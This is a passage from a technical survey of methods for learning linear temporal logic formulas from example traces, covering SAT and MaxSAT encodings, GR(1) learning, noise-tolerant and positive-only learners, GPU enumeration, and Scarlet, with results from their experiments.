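One of their examples is an algorithm that is supposed to keep two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. The propositions record which line of code each process is about to execute. From a normal run, an ordinary learner may return the single proposition a1₀, which means that process 0 starts at its first line. Further runs don't help, because every run starts there. Requiring the form G φ is not enough either, since the learner may answer G F a1₀. The analyst therefore also forbids temporal operators inside φ and asks ATLAS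 to use the propositions cs₀ and cs₁ as much as possible, which mark the code that accesses the resource. ATLAS then returns

G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁)

This is the intended property, that the two processes never use the resource together. But the analyst already knew that the property was an invariant and which two propositions it involved, so only the relation between those propositions had to be learned from the traces.

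In other cases the user contributes less. Zhang and colleagues based a model of a voting machine on an election fraud in Kentucky, in which officials changed votes when voters left the booth without confirming their choice. They asked only for invariants without inner temporal operators and let ATLAS list several solutions in order of size. Two of these were useful. One requires a voter to be in the booth whenever someone selects a candidate, and the other allows an official in the booth only while the machine is at the password stage.

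ATLAS can also repair a specification. For example, a robot arm may have the specification F green ∧ G ¬red, which requires it to reach a green region and avoid a red one. If the designer now wants the arm to visit a blue region as well, they can label some demonstrations according to the new requirement and use ATLAS to find a formula that keeps as much of the old one as possible.

With such objectives, ATLAS returns the separating formula that is best by the user's criterion rather than the smallest one. The user also has to set an upper limit on the number of nodes, and ATLAS finds no formula that exceeds it. If the user wants the smallest formula, ATLAS can minimise the number of tree nodes instead of distinct subformulas. It does this by forbidding operators from having more than one parent, so that a repeated subformula counts each time it appears.

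Constraints reduce the number of acceptable formulas but do not necessarily make the search faster. The solver still has variables and rules for every temporal operator at every node, including operators the constraints exclude.

### A fixed skeleton for GR(1)

Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, remove the temporal operators from the encoding altogether. Their tool, GR1MINE, learns specifications in GR(1), a fragment of LTL for systems that react to an environment. A GR(1) formula states that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system meets certain guarantees:

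(E₀ ∧ G E ∧ G F J₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Jₘ) → (S₀ ∧ G S ∧ G F K₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Kₖ)

E₀ and S₀ describe the initial situation, E and S must always hold, and each J and K must hold infinitely often. For example, G F request → G F deliver means that if people keep asking for cups, the robot keeps delivering them. Engineers value GR(1) specifications because they can generate a controller from one in time polynomial in the number of system states, while the same task for general LTL takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

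The temporal operators occur only in these fixed places, so the solver only has to find the propositional formulas that fill them. Checking the fixed parts is easy. For instance, G F J holds on a lasso exactly when J holds at some step of the loop.

GR1MINE starts with one literal (a proposition or its negation) in each propositional formula and tries different numbers of assumptions and guarantees. If none of these combinations separates the sample, it moves on to two literals, and so on. Only the constraints that compare the formula with the traces' labels change between combinations, so the solver can keep everything else, including what it has learned from earlier failures.

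Kouteili and colleagues used 60 GR(1) hardware specifications from the Syntech collection and 60 non-GR(1) specifications from SYNTCOMP, a competition for tools that generate controllers. For each specification, they generated 20 positive and 20 negative traces of length 6 and gave every tool three minutes. They ran ATLAS both without restrictions and with a simple GR(1) template. The last column of the table shows the number of formulas for which a controller exists.

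| Tool | Syntech, solved of 60 | SYNTCOMP, solved of 60 | Realisable formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1MINE | 60 | 38 | 98 of 98 |
| ATLAS, unrestricted | 33 | 18 | 39 of 51 |
| ATLAS, GR(1) template | 22 | 1 | 23 of 23 |

ATLAS solved fewer problems with the template than without it. Kouteili and colleagues attribute this to the encoding, which keeps the full semantics of LTL and adds the template to it. The comparison with GR1MINE is not quite even, because the template they gave ATLAS had only one assumption and one guarantee and no initial or safety conditions, so it allowed fewer formulas than GR1MINE does.

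A general learner such as unrestricted ATLAS can return unrealisable formulas because it does not distinguish the environment's propositions from the system's. In one case, it returned F x₁₆, where x₁₆ is a request signal from the environment. This formula separates the traces, but no controller can force the environment to send a request. GR1MINE makes the distinction, so it can use x₁₆ in an assumption but not as a guarantee of the system. The realisable formulas from unrestricted ATLAS were trivial, such as F p for a single proposition p.

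A tool counts as solving a problem here if it returns any formula that separates the 40 traces, even if that formula does not match the original specification. GR1MINE also does not guarantee the smallest formula. It may return a long implication when a short formula outside GR(1) would separate the traces, and it increases the number of literals for all parts of the formula at once. The 22 SYNTCOMP problems it failed to solve come from specifications with temporal patterns that GR(1) excludes.

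The fixed skeleton also leaves open which propositions to use, and in the hitting set reductions this choice alone makes the problem hard. GR1MINE's running times vary accordingly. It took 13 seconds in total for one family of eight Syntech problems and 356 seconds for another.

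## Noisy, uncertain and positive-only traces

The exact learners described above trust every label, so a single wrong one can change the formula they return. Take all eight traces of three letters over a and b, and count a trace as positive if b occurs in it. Only aaa is then negative, and F b, of size 2, separates the sample. Now suppose that someone labels aba as negative by mistake. F b no longer fits, and a smallest separating formula is

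b ∨ X X b

This has size 5 and means that b occurs at the first or third step. The extra nodes only serve to accommodate the mistake.

A wrong label can also leave the learner with no formula that fits the examples. If two runs of a robot produce the same trace and someone labels one a success and the other a failure, no formula can separate them. Without negation, this can happen even when the traces differ. No negation-free formula holds on aab and fails on aabb, so if aab is a positive example, mislabeling aabb as negative rules out every negation-free formula.

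### Labels as soft constraints

*MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2022) lets the learner misclassify some traces. The user sets a threshold κ, and the learner looks for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a fraction κ of the traces.

The method keeps most of Neider and Gavran's SAT encoding but, like ATLAS, uses a MaxSAT solver. The rules that make the variables describe a formula and those that compute its truth values on each trace stay hard, meaning that the solver has to satisfy them. Only the labels become soft, or optional, constraints. The solver gains a weight for each positive trace on which the formula holds at the first step and each negative trace on which it fails there. If each of m traces has weight 1/m, the total weight gained is 1 minus the error.

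The learner maximises this weight for formulas of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops when it reaches at least 1 − κ. The result has the smallest size that meets the threshold and the lowest error among formulas of that size. (Size here is the number of distinct subformulas.)

In the example with the mislabelled aba, the best formula of size 1 is b, which agrees with six of the eight labels, while F b agrees with seven. The learner correctly returns F b with κ = 0.125, but with κ = 0.25 it stops at b, which means only that the trace starts with b. So the user needs a fairly good estimate of how many labels are wrong.

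Equal weights can make a trivial formula look accurate if one class is much larger than the other. With one positive and 99 negative traces, the formula "false" has an error of 1%. Gaglione and colleagues therefore also use balanced weights, which give each class half of the total weight, so that "false" has an error of 50%. They need these weights for a second method, which joins several small formulas into a decision tree and does not guarantee a smallest formula.

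### What tolerance gained in the experiments

Gaglione and colleagues generated 148 samples from 12 common specification patterns, such as F p and G(p → G q). Each sample had between 12 and 1,000 traces of up to 15 steps. They also made a noisy version of each sample by flipping up to 5% of its labels. Each learner had 15 minutes per sample.

| Learner | Timeouts, clean | Average size, clean | Timeouts, noisy | Average size, noisy |
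|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (exact) | 36 | 3.76 | 124 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.001 | 47 | 3.47 | 130 | 4.89 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 2.86 | 87 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 2.59 | 40 | 2.54 |

The noise raised the exact learner's timeouts from 36 to 124. With κ = 0.1, the MaxSAT learner timed out on only 40 noisy samples, so it found a formula for at least 84 of those on which the exact learner timed out. The decision trees did about as well, with 38 timeouts at their most permissive setting, but their average size was 57.

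The time savings come from stopping at a smaller formula size, and Gaglione and colleagues found no gain on samples where both learners returned formulas of the same size. The MaxSAT solver itself is not faster, because MaxSAT is harder to solve than SAT. With κ = 0.001, a sample of fewer than 1,000 traces allows no errors, so the learner solves practically the same problem as the exact learner, and it timed out more often.

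*Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022), an overview of the method, reports a speedup of orders of magnitude on noisy samples. The average times, 781 and 276 seconds, differ by less than a factor of three, but runs were stopped at the time limit, so the averages don't show how long the exact learner would have needed.

The clean samples had no noise to ignore, yet the average formula size still fell from 3.76 to 2.59 with κ = 0.1, even though the learner finished on ten more samples. Only three of the 12 patterns have three or fewer distinct subformulas. A tolerant learner can therefore discard part of the real specification along with the noise, and neither size nor running time shows when this happens.

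Learners that do not guarantee the smallest formula can also tolerate noise. *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) compares one of them, Scarlet, with the MaxSAT method on 256 samples at thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10%, and finds that Scarlet is faster.

### Why tolerance does not remove the hardness

The noisy problem with κ = 0 is the original problem, so if κ is part of the input, the noisy problem is NP-hard for every fragment in which exact learning is NP-hard. It also stays in NP for the fragments with the short formula property. Any formula, however large, separates the traces that satisfy it from those that don't, so by the short formula property, some formula of polynomial size classifies the sample in the same way. This formula has the same error and can serve as the certificate.

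This does not settle whether the problem remains hard at a fixed tolerance such as 10%. The two hitting set reductions with a large alphabet have only one negative or one positive trace, so a formula with the same truth value on every trace can misclassify just one. Giving the positive and negative classes equal total weight rules out such formulas, because that one error then counts as 50%.

With balanced weights, the reduction for F and ∨ can be adapted to κ = 0.1. If the hitting set instance has 80 sets, we add 20 more, each containing one number that occurs in no other set. This gives 100 positive traces, each with a weight of 0.5%, so the formula may misclassify 20 of them. If k numbers hit the original 80 sets, the corresponding formula misclassifies only the 20 new traces and meets the threshold.

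Conversely, suppose a formula with k letters meets the threshold. Some of its letters may stand for new numbers, each of which hits only one set. If j letters do, the formula misses 20 − j of the new sets and can therefore miss at most j original ones. Replacing the j new numbers with one number from each missed original set gives a hitting set of size at most k. So the problem stays NP-hard even if the learner may always ignore a tenth of the total weight.

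### When the observations are wrong

A faulty sensor corrupts the trace rather than its label. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) treat every trace within a user-chosen Hamming distance d of the recorded one as a candidate for the true trace. Here, the Hamming distance between two traces of equal length is the number of places where a proposition holds in one trace but not in the other.

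Suppose the recorded trace has two steps, with only a holding at the first and only b at the second, written {a}{b}. For d = 1 there are five candidates:

{a}{b}, {}{b}, {a,b}{b}, {a}{a,b} and {a}{}

The number of candidates grows quickly with d. A trace with ten steps and five propositions has 51 candidates for d = 1, 1,276 for d = 2 and about 251,000 for d = 4. The encoding needs truth values for each.

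Each candidate also has a selection variable z, which is 1 if the solver selects it. The formula must hold on every selected candidate of a positive trace and fail on every selected candidate of a negative one. These constraints are hard. The soft constraint is that the solver should select at least one candidate for each recorded trace. For a trace with candidates 1 to r, the product

(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) … (1 − zᵣ)

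is 1 if the solver selects none of them and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises the average of these products over all recorded traces, and the threshold κ limits how large that average may be. Minimising an arithmetic expression in variables that are 0 or 1, subject to logical constraints, is called pseudo-Boolean optimisation.

This freedom weakens the evidence that each trace provides. If {a}{b} is the only positive trace, {}{b} is the only negative one, and d = 1, the formula a fits because a holds at the first step of the positive trace but not of the negative one. The formula b also fits, although b holds at the first step of neither recording, because the solver can select {a,b}{b} for the positive trace and {}{} for the negative one. The objective does not favour candidates closer to the recording, so it gives no reason to prefer a.

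Fahim and colleagues generated traces from known formulas, changed one proposition within a window of one to four steps, and compared their learner with the MaxSAT method of Gaglione and colleagues. Their own learner lets the user require certain propositions to appear in the formula. For a fairer comparison, they added this option to a second version of the MaxSAT learner. On six common patterns, the two learners with this option returned the following formulas:

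| True formula | MaxSAT with required propositions | Pseudo-Boolean learner |
|---|---|---|
| G(p → G q) | p → G q (1.3 s) | G(p → q) (4.3 s) |
| F p → (¬q U p) | (q → p) U p (6 s) | ¬q U p (23.5 s) |
| G ¬q | ¬q (2 s) | ¬q (7.1 s) |
| G ¬q ∨ F(q ∧ F p) | p → X q (1.7 s) | (p → q) U q (5.2 s) |
| F q | q (0.05 s) | q (0.05 s) |
| F p → (q U p) | q U p (1.04 s) | q U p (30.5 s) |

Neither learner recovered any of the true formulas. In four of the six rows, the two learners' answers are equivalent. This includes the second row, because p is false before it first occurs, so q → p means the same as ¬q at those steps. The original MaxSAT learner did worse, mostly returning a single proposition or its negation.

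A second test used an air-conditioning system with the rule G((hot ∧ occupied) → X ac), which means that if the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four settings, the pseudo-Boolean learner returned G(ac → occupied). This formula relates the right propositions but reverses the implication and omits the temperature and the delay. The pseudo-Boolean learner took between 6.5 and 73 seconds, whereas both versions of the MaxSAT learner took at most 8.2 seconds. Fahim and colleagues consider their formulas closer to the true ones overall, but they call the results preliminary and have not yet developed a numerical measure of closeness.

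### Positive traces only

Sometimes there are no negative traces. Recording the failures of a medical device or a self-driving car could injure people, and someone who watches a finished system cannot observe what it must never do. Neider and Roy point out that the smallest consistent formula is then "true", which holds on every trace and contains no information about the task.

Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, look for a formula that is as specific as possible. One formula is more specific than another if it implies the other but the other does not imply it, so fewer traces satisfy it. This preference alone would lead to a formula that holds only on the given traces. They avoid this overfitting with a bound n on the number of distinct subformulas, an approach that Avellaneda and Petrenko introduced for automata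 in 2018. The learner must find a formula within the bound that holds on all positive traces, such that no other formula meeting both conditions is more specific.

There can be several answers. For the positive traces ab and aab and n = 2, a and F b are both answers. Neither implies the other, since aa satisfies only a, and ba satisfies only F b. With a larger n, the learner can combine the two into a ∧ F b, and with a large enough n it can write a formula that only the two given traces satisfy. The user has to choose the bound n, which determines how far the formula generalises.

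To find such a formula, the learner generates its own negative traces. It starts with "true" and uses a solver to search for another formula within the bound that holds on the positive traces. Suppose the solver returns F a. F a is more specific than "true", so it becomes the current formula, and the learner adds a trace that violates it, such as b, to the negative traces. This rules out both "true" and F b in later rounds. The solver might then return a, which is more specific than F a, and the learner adds the negative trace ba. If the solver returns a formula that allows traces the current one forbids, the learner adds one of those traces instead. The loop ends when the solver finds no new formula.

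In this example, the learner still has to discard formulas equivalent to a, such as ¬b and a ∨ a, one by one. Each attempt requires the solver to solve another instance of the original learning problem with positive and negative traces. The learner must also check whether one formula implies the other and generate a trace on which they differ, which it does by translating the formulas into automata that can be doubly exponentially larger. The number of rounds is finite because only finitely many formulas fall within the bound, but this is a very weak limit.

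Roy and colleagues reduce the number of rounds with a second algorithm. Its encoding also requires some trace to satisfy the current formula but violate the new one, so the solver no longer returns equivalent formulas. To guarantee a correct result, the encoding would have to cover traces of length up to 2^(2^(n+1)), a 617-digit number when n = 10. In practice they stop at length 8 and give up the guarantee.

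Fewer rounds do not always save time. In a similar experiment with automata, a method that encodes the whole comparison in the solver's constraints needed on average 14% as many rounds as one based on generated traces, but took slightly longer.

For formulas, the second algorithm was about three times as fast as the first. Roy and colleagues tested both on 12 patterns of the same kinds as in the MaxSAT experiments, with 10,000 positive traces of length 10 for each pattern. They set the size bound n to 10 and the time limit to 1,000 seconds. The second algorithm returned a formula at least as specific as the true one for five patterns, and the first did so for three. Two of the 12 patterns have 17 and 19 distinct subformulas as written, which is above the bound of 10.

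They also applied the algorithms to 10,000 traces of a simulated drone. One of the learned formulas was G(yaw → roll), which means the drone changes its roll angle whenever it changes its yaw angle. The formula is easy to read and plausible for an aircraft that banks into its turns, but positive traces alone cannot show whether the drone's task requires this regularity in its flight.

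## Exhaustive enumeration on CPUs and GPUs

The learners described so far turn the sample into constraints and leave the search to a solver. An enumerator instead builds formulas from the smallest up and tests each on the traces. Solvers are not optimised for temporal logic, and according to Neider and Roy, this often limits how far they scale. Enumeration still takes time exponential in the size of the formula, but each step can take very little computation. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Ghiorzi, Colledanchise and colleagues (2023) used enumeration to find the shortest formulas that explain why a robot with a draining battery failed at its task, both in simulation and in the real world.

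### Building formulas by size

The formulas of size 1 are the atomic propositions. To build those of size k + 1, the learner puts each of ¬, X, F and G in front of every formula of size k. It also uses ∧, ∨ and U to join every pair of formulas whose sizes add up to k. A formula of size 4, for example, is either ¬, X, F or G in front of a formula of size 3, or a formula of size 1 and one of size 2 joined by ∧, ∨ or U.

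The learner tests each formula as soon as it builds it and stops at the first one that separates the sample. This formula is minimal because every smaller one has already failed, so the learner can test formulas of the same size in any order.

Bottom-up search works well when size is counted in tree nodes, because the size of φ ∧ ψ is then the size of φ plus the size of ψ plus one. The SAT learner instead minimises the number of distinct subformulas, which also depends on which parts φ and ψ share. In bottom-up search, a user can still give the operators different weights, for example to discourage U, and the search then enumerates formulas by total weight.

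To tolerate wrong labels, the learner only needs to accept the first formula that classifies, say, 90% of the traces correctly. This is still the smallest formula that meets the threshold.

With two letters and the seven operators above, there are 2 formulas of size 1, 8 of size 2, 44 of size 3, 673,856 of size 8 and about 39 million of size 10.

### One bit per position

To test a formula, the learner needs its truth value at the start of each trace. It computes this from the truth values of the formula's parts, as in the table for the cup formula. In *LTL learning on GPUs*, Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024) store each row of such a table as a string of bits, one for each position of the trace. Bathie and colleagues call this string the *characteristic sequence* of the formula on the trace. The formula's sequences for all traces in the sample form its *characteristic table*.

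Logical operators then become operations that a processor can apply to 64 bits at once. The sequence for φ ∧ ψ is the bitwise "and" of the sequences for φ and ψ, and ∨ and ¬ work the same way. X φ holds at a step if φ holds at the next one, so its sequence is φ's sequence shifted one place left, with a 0 added at the end.

Bathie and colleagues illustrate this with the formula X a and the sample P = {aabaa, baaa}, N = {abab, aab}. The first two rows below show their example, and the others continue the search:

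| Formula | aabaa (P) | baaa (P) | abab (N) | aab (N) | First bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11011 | 0111 | 1010 | 110 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| X a | 10110 | 1110 | 0100 | 100 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| G a | 00011 | 0111 | 0000 | 000 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| F G a | 11111 | 1111 | 0000 | 000 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

A formula separates the sample if its first bits are 1, 1, 0, 0. X a fails because it also holds on the negative trace aab, whose second letter is an a. No other formula of size 2 separates the sample. At size 3 the learner finds F G a, which means the trace ends in a.

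Only the first bits decide whether a formula separates the sample, but the learner has to keep the later bits to build larger formulas. For example, F a and F b both hold at the start of all four traces, so their first bits are the same. Their later bits differ, which is why G F a separates the sample while G F b holds only on the two negative traces.

### "Eventually" and "until" in a few shifts

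F φ is equivalent to φ ∨ X φ ∨ X X φ and so on up to the end of the trace. Computing these terms one by one takes 63 shifts for a trace of 64 steps. Valizadeh and colleagues need only six, because they double the distance each time. In each round they shift the current sequence and combine the result with the unshifted one by "or". For the word "squeegee" and the proposition g, this gives:

| Round | Sequence |
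|---|---|
| start: g | 00000100 |
| shift by 1 | 00001100 |
| shift by 2 | 00111100 |
| shift by 4: F g | 11111100 |

After the first round, a bit is 1 if g occurs at that step or the next. After the second round, each bit covers four steps, and after the third, eight. Each round doubles the range by combining two adjacent windows of equal length, so a trace of length ℓ needs about log₂ ℓ rounds. G φ can be computed from F and negation as ¬F¬φ.

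For φ U ψ, the learner may jump ahead several steps only if φ holds at every step it passes. It therefore updates two sequences. The first records where φ holds for the next 1, 2, 4, … steps in a row, including the current one. The second records where ψ occurs within that range, with φ holding until then. In each round, the learner shifts the second sequence, takes the "and" with the first, and adds the result to the second by "or". It then updates the first by taking the "and" with its own shifted copy. Suppose φ fails at steps 3 and 8 of an eight-step trace, and ψ holds only at step 8:

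| Round | φ holds throughout the range | φ U ψ within the range |
|---|---|---|
| start | 11011110 | 00000001 |
| shift by 1 | 10011100 | 00000011 |
| shift by 2 | 00010000 | 00001111 |
| shift by 4 | not needed | 00011111 |

The result correctly shows that φ U ψ holds only from step 4 onwards, because φ fails at step 3. In the last round, the shifted sequence is 11110000, and the "and" with 00010000 keeps only step 4. Using the original sequence for φ would wrongly have kept steps 1 and 2 as well, because φ holds at both and the jump skips over the failure at step 3.

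Earlier learners checked the until operator by walking through the trace from each position, which takes quadratic time. The logarithmic count assumes that a shift is a single operation, which is realistic for traces of up to 64 steps. A longer trace occupies several machine words, and each shift must process all of them.

### Discarding formulas with the same table

Many formulas are redundant. For example, F F a has the same table as F a, and replacing one with the other inside a larger formula does not change the larger formula's table. The learner therefore discards any new formula that has the same table as an earlier one, a technique called pruning by observational equivalence.

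Even with this pruning, the learner still finds a separating formula of minimal size. Suppose a minimal separating formula contains a part that the learner has discarded. The learner has kept another formula with the same table, which is no larger because it came earlier. Replacing the part with this formula leaves the table of the whole formula unchanged, since each operator computes its table only from the tables of its arguments. Repeating this for every discarded part, starting with the smallest, gives a separating formula that has the same size and that the learner builds.

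On the four example traces, the eight formulas of size 2 produce six new tables, because ¬a has the same table as b, and ¬b has the same table as a. If the learner enumerated all 44 formulas of size 3, it would find only 12 new tables.

All these duplicates are equivalent on every word over a and b. Other formulas have the same table only because of the sample. For example, b ∧ X b requires two b's in a row, which never occurs in the four traces, so it has the same table as "false". The learner can discard it even though it holds on bba.

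Syntactic rules cannot detect such cases. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses rules that discard formulas such as G G φ or F φ ∨ F ψ, which have smaller equivalents on all finite traces. Limiting the rules to such equivalences makes sense for a learner that queries new traces to choose between formulas. If it merged b ∧ X b with "false", it could no longer query bba to determine which is right.

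A learner that merges formulas with the same table reports only one of them. If two minimal formulas agree on the sample but differ on other traces, the order of enumeration determines which one the user sees.

### The two walls

Bathie and colleagues describe two obstacles to enumerating larger formulas. The first is the number of formulas, which makes it hard to get much beyond size 8 even with pruning. The second is memory, because the learner has to keep the tables of smaller formulas to build larger ones and recognise duplicates.

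With 64 traces of 64 bits each, the table for one formula takes 512 bytes, so 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 31 million tables. There are about 45 million formulas of size at most 10 over two propositions, so their tables would not fit without pruning. With more propositions, the memory would fill at a smaller formula size.

Adding traces makes both problems worse. Doubling the number of traces doubles the size of each table and weakens the pruning, because two formulas must then agree at more positions to count as equivalent. A new trace can split a group of equivalent formulas but never merge two groups. Adding bba to the example would give b ∧ X b and "false" different tables.

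Longer traces have the same effect because they also add positions. The example has 16 positions, so there are at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different tables, however large the formulas become. For 100 traces of ten steps, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too high to matter in practice. With or without pruning, the naive running-time bound grows only in proportion to the amount of trace data. But as the sample grows, pruning removes fewer formulas, so the running time gets closer to that bound.

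Some pruning is always possible, because formulas such as F F a and F a agree on every trace. In a July 2024 talk about their learner, Valizadeh and colleagues conjectured that the proportion of formulas with a new meaning tends to zero as size increases. Even if this is true, the number of different meanings still grows exponentially. A formula with 3m − 2 nodes can specify the first m letters of a trace, as a ∧ X(b ∧ X a) does for m = 3. Over two letters there are 2^m such formulas, all with different meanings.

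*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) also enumerates LTL formulas by size, but checks them with probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability that a stochastic system satisfies a formula.

### What the GPU adds

A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains thousands of small units that execute the same instruction simultaneously on different data. It works best when the program has no data-dependent branches, because units that take different branches must wait for one another. A loop that follows a trace until φ fails is poorly suited to a GPU because it stops at a different step for each formula.

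The shifts avoid this problem. F takes six rounds for every formula and trace. Valizadeh and colleagues store the sequences of a table next to each other in memory, one 64-bit integer per trace, so that the GPU can read them in order. This layout stores some information twice. In the example, the traces aabaa and baaa both end in aa, and any formula has the same truth values on these two endings. The 16 positions correspond to only 12 different endings, so 12 bits would be enough. But if traces shared bits, the truth value at the next step would not always be in the neighbouring bit, so X would no longer be a simple shift.

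Formulas of the same size depend only on smaller ones, so the GPU can build and test them all at once. If several of them separate the sample, all are minimal. Neither the layout nor the parallelism affects the guarantee of minimality.

They don't remove the exponential growth either. Over two letters, the number of formulas eventually grows by a factor of about 9 with each added node, so a machine that is a thousand times faster can only search formulas about three nodes larger in the same time. It also fills its memory sooner. In their talk, Valizadeh and colleagues said that the growth of the stored tables was the main limit on scaling, and that checking for duplicates was the most computationally intensive part of the search.

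### Relaxed uniqueness checks

Valizadeh and colleagues therefore made the duplicate check less strict. Their implementation handles up to 64 traces of up to 63 steps at once, so a table can have up to 4,032 bits. If a table has more than 126 bits, the learner hashes it to 126 bits. Equal tables always get the same hash, but different tables can also share one. The learner discards any formula whose hash has occurred before, so it may discard a formula whose table is new.

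The result still separates the sample, because the learner tests each formula on its full table before it checks for duplicates. But the result may no longer be minimal, because the learner can wrongly discard a part that every minimal formula needs. In the worst case, the learner returns a formula that describes the positive traces one by one.

For tables of at most 126 bits, which hold up to 12 traces of ten steps, the check is exact and the learner guarantees a minimal formula. Samples that exceed the implementation's limits have to be split, and recombining the partial formulas can also produce a formula that is not minimal.

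Measuring the loss on larger samples requires knowing the true minimum. Valizadeh and colleagues started with eight positive and eight negative traces of two to five letters, for which the exact search finds a minimal formula. They then added longer traces that this formula classifies correctly. The formula stays minimal for the enlarged sample, because any smaller formula that separated it would also separate the original sample.

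They compared the hash with a much cruder method that keeps only about the first two bits of each sequence when there are 64 traces:

| Traces (positive + negative) | Extra size, hash | Out of memory, hash | Extra size, first bits | Out of memory, first bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 12 + 12 | 1.9% | 24.5% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
| 20 + 20 | 0.4% | 32.9% | 4.1% | 22.4% |
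| 32 + 32 | 0.2% | 40.3% | 2.7% | 26.3% |

The formulas are close to minimal on average, but this average excludes runs that exhaust the memory, because they return no formula. With 32 + 32 traces, the 0.2% for the hash therefore covers only about 60% of the samples, probably the easier ones. The crude method discards more formulas, which makes the resulting formulas larger but leaves more memory free.

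A hash that spread the tables evenly over all 126-bit values should cause no loss, because the chance that any two of 31 million tables would receive the same value is less than 1 in 10²³. The small losses shown in the table therefore suggest that the hash is uneven.

Another experiment supports this. As Valizadeh and colleagues deleted more bits of the hash, the learner kept finding minimal formulas until only about 75 to 60 bits were left, then abruptly began to run out of memory or time. They had expected the formulas to become gradually larger, and they have no explanation for the result. Chance alone is unlikely to be the cause, because even a 60-bit hash, if evenly distributed, would give two of 31 million tables the same value in fewer than one run in a thousand.

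No later GPU learner for LTL seems to have appeared by December 2026. Bathie and colleagues expect their CPU method to be highly parallelisable, but leave a GPU version to future work.

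## Faster learners that give up the smallest formula

The catalogue formula is quick to write down but far too large, and the smallest formula can take exponential time to find. Most of the faster learners work between these extremes by finding short formulas that each handle part of the sample, then joining them with "and" and "or".

### Decision trees over small formulas

Neider and Gavran presented their SAT learner together with a faster method that may not find the smallest formula. The faster method runs the SAT learner on small subsets of the sample, for example three positive and three negative traces, and collects the resulting formulas. It stops when, for every pair of a positive and a negative trace, some collected formula holds on the positive trace and fails on the negative one.

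Each trace then becomes a row of truth values, one for each collected formula. A standard algorithm learns a decision tree from these rows. Each inner node tests one formula, and each leaf is marked "true" or "false". Two traces with different labels never have the same row, so some tree classifies the whole sample correctly. Neider and Gavran ensure the algorithm finds one by turning off pruning, a step that simplifies trees but introduces some errors.

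For samples generated from G(p1 → G p0), which means that p0 holds from the first p1 onwards, one of the learned trees corresponds to

[G(p1 → p0) ∧ (¬p1 U G p0)] ∨ [G(p1 → p0) ∧ ¬(¬p1 U G p0) ∧ ¬F p1]

This formula is equivalent to the original on every trace, but it has 14 distinct subformulas instead of 5. The test G(p1 → p0) is redundant because it follows both from ¬p1 U G p0 and from ¬F p1. A decision tree algorithm chooses tests by how well they split the sample, so it does not detect such implications.

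The subsets can come from two sampling strategies. One draws k positive and k negative traces at random and favours those that the collected formulas still misclassify. It might in theory run forever, though it always stopped in the experiments. The other draws k pairs of a positive and a negative trace, learns a formula that separates them, removes all pairs that this formula separates, and repeats until no pairs are left. Neider and Gavran tested both on 192 samples of 50 to 5,000 traces:

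| Strategy | k | Timeouts | Average time | Average nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traces | 3 | 0 | 21.0 s | 3.05 |
| traces | 6 | 4 | 35.3 s | 1.47 |
| traces | 10 | 8 | 42.7 s | 1.20 |
| pairs | 3 | 4 | 30.9 s | 1.37 |
| pairs | 6 | 12 | 48.5 s | 1.19 |
| pairs | 10 | 21 | 48.1 s | 1.06 |

With larger subsets, the trees shrink to little more than one node, because the formula that the SAT learner finds from one subset usually fits the whole sample. The tree learner never timed out when it drew three positive and three negative traces at a time, whereas the SAT learner on its own often timed out on samples of more than 2,000 traces. The formulas from the trees were on average 1.41 times as large as the smallest ones. About 70% were the same size as the smallest, and a few were four times as large.

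These samples came from short specification patterns, so a few traces were often enough to recover them. For a long specification, the SAT learner would have to either find a large formula for some subset or return many partial formulas, which would make the tree larger.

### Scarlet and directed formulas

Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, do without a solver. Their tool, Scarlet, enumerates only formulas that describe events in a fixed order, which they call *directed formulas*. A directed formula is a chain of requirements. Each requirement lists propositions that must hold or fail at one step, and the next one applies either exactly n steps later or at least n steps later. For example,

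F((p ∧ q) ∧ F X X ¬p)

means that p and q hold together at some step, and that p fails at some step at least two steps after that. Subword formulas are the special case with one proposition per requirement and no X.

Raha and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that must visit an office (o) before it goes to a rubbish container (c). It also passes through a hallway (h) and must avoid a wet area (w):

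- positive trace: hhhhohch
- negative traces: hhhhchohh, hhhhhowchhh and hhhhhwowcww

For each formula and trace, Scarlet stores the steps at which the last requirement can be met. For F o, this is step 5 in the positive trace and step 7 in the first negative one. To extend the formula with "and c at least one step later", Scarlet only looks for a c after these steps. It finds one at step 7 of the positive trace and none in the first negative trace. This shows that F(o ∧ F X c) holds on the positive trace and fails on the first negative one, without evaluating the formula from scratch. Scarlet also takes the distances between requirements from the traces, which avoids many formulas that match nothing.

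Directed formulas contain no G, so Scarlet finds formulas with G by swapping the positive and negative traces, running the same search and negating the results. For instance, F w becomes G ¬w.

The other two negative traces satisfy F(o ∧ F X c), but they enter the wet area. The conjunction

F(o ∧ F X c) ∧ G ¬w

therefore separates the sample. Scarlet looks for such combinations greedily. It gives each formula the score

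(number of correctly classified traces) / (√size + 1)

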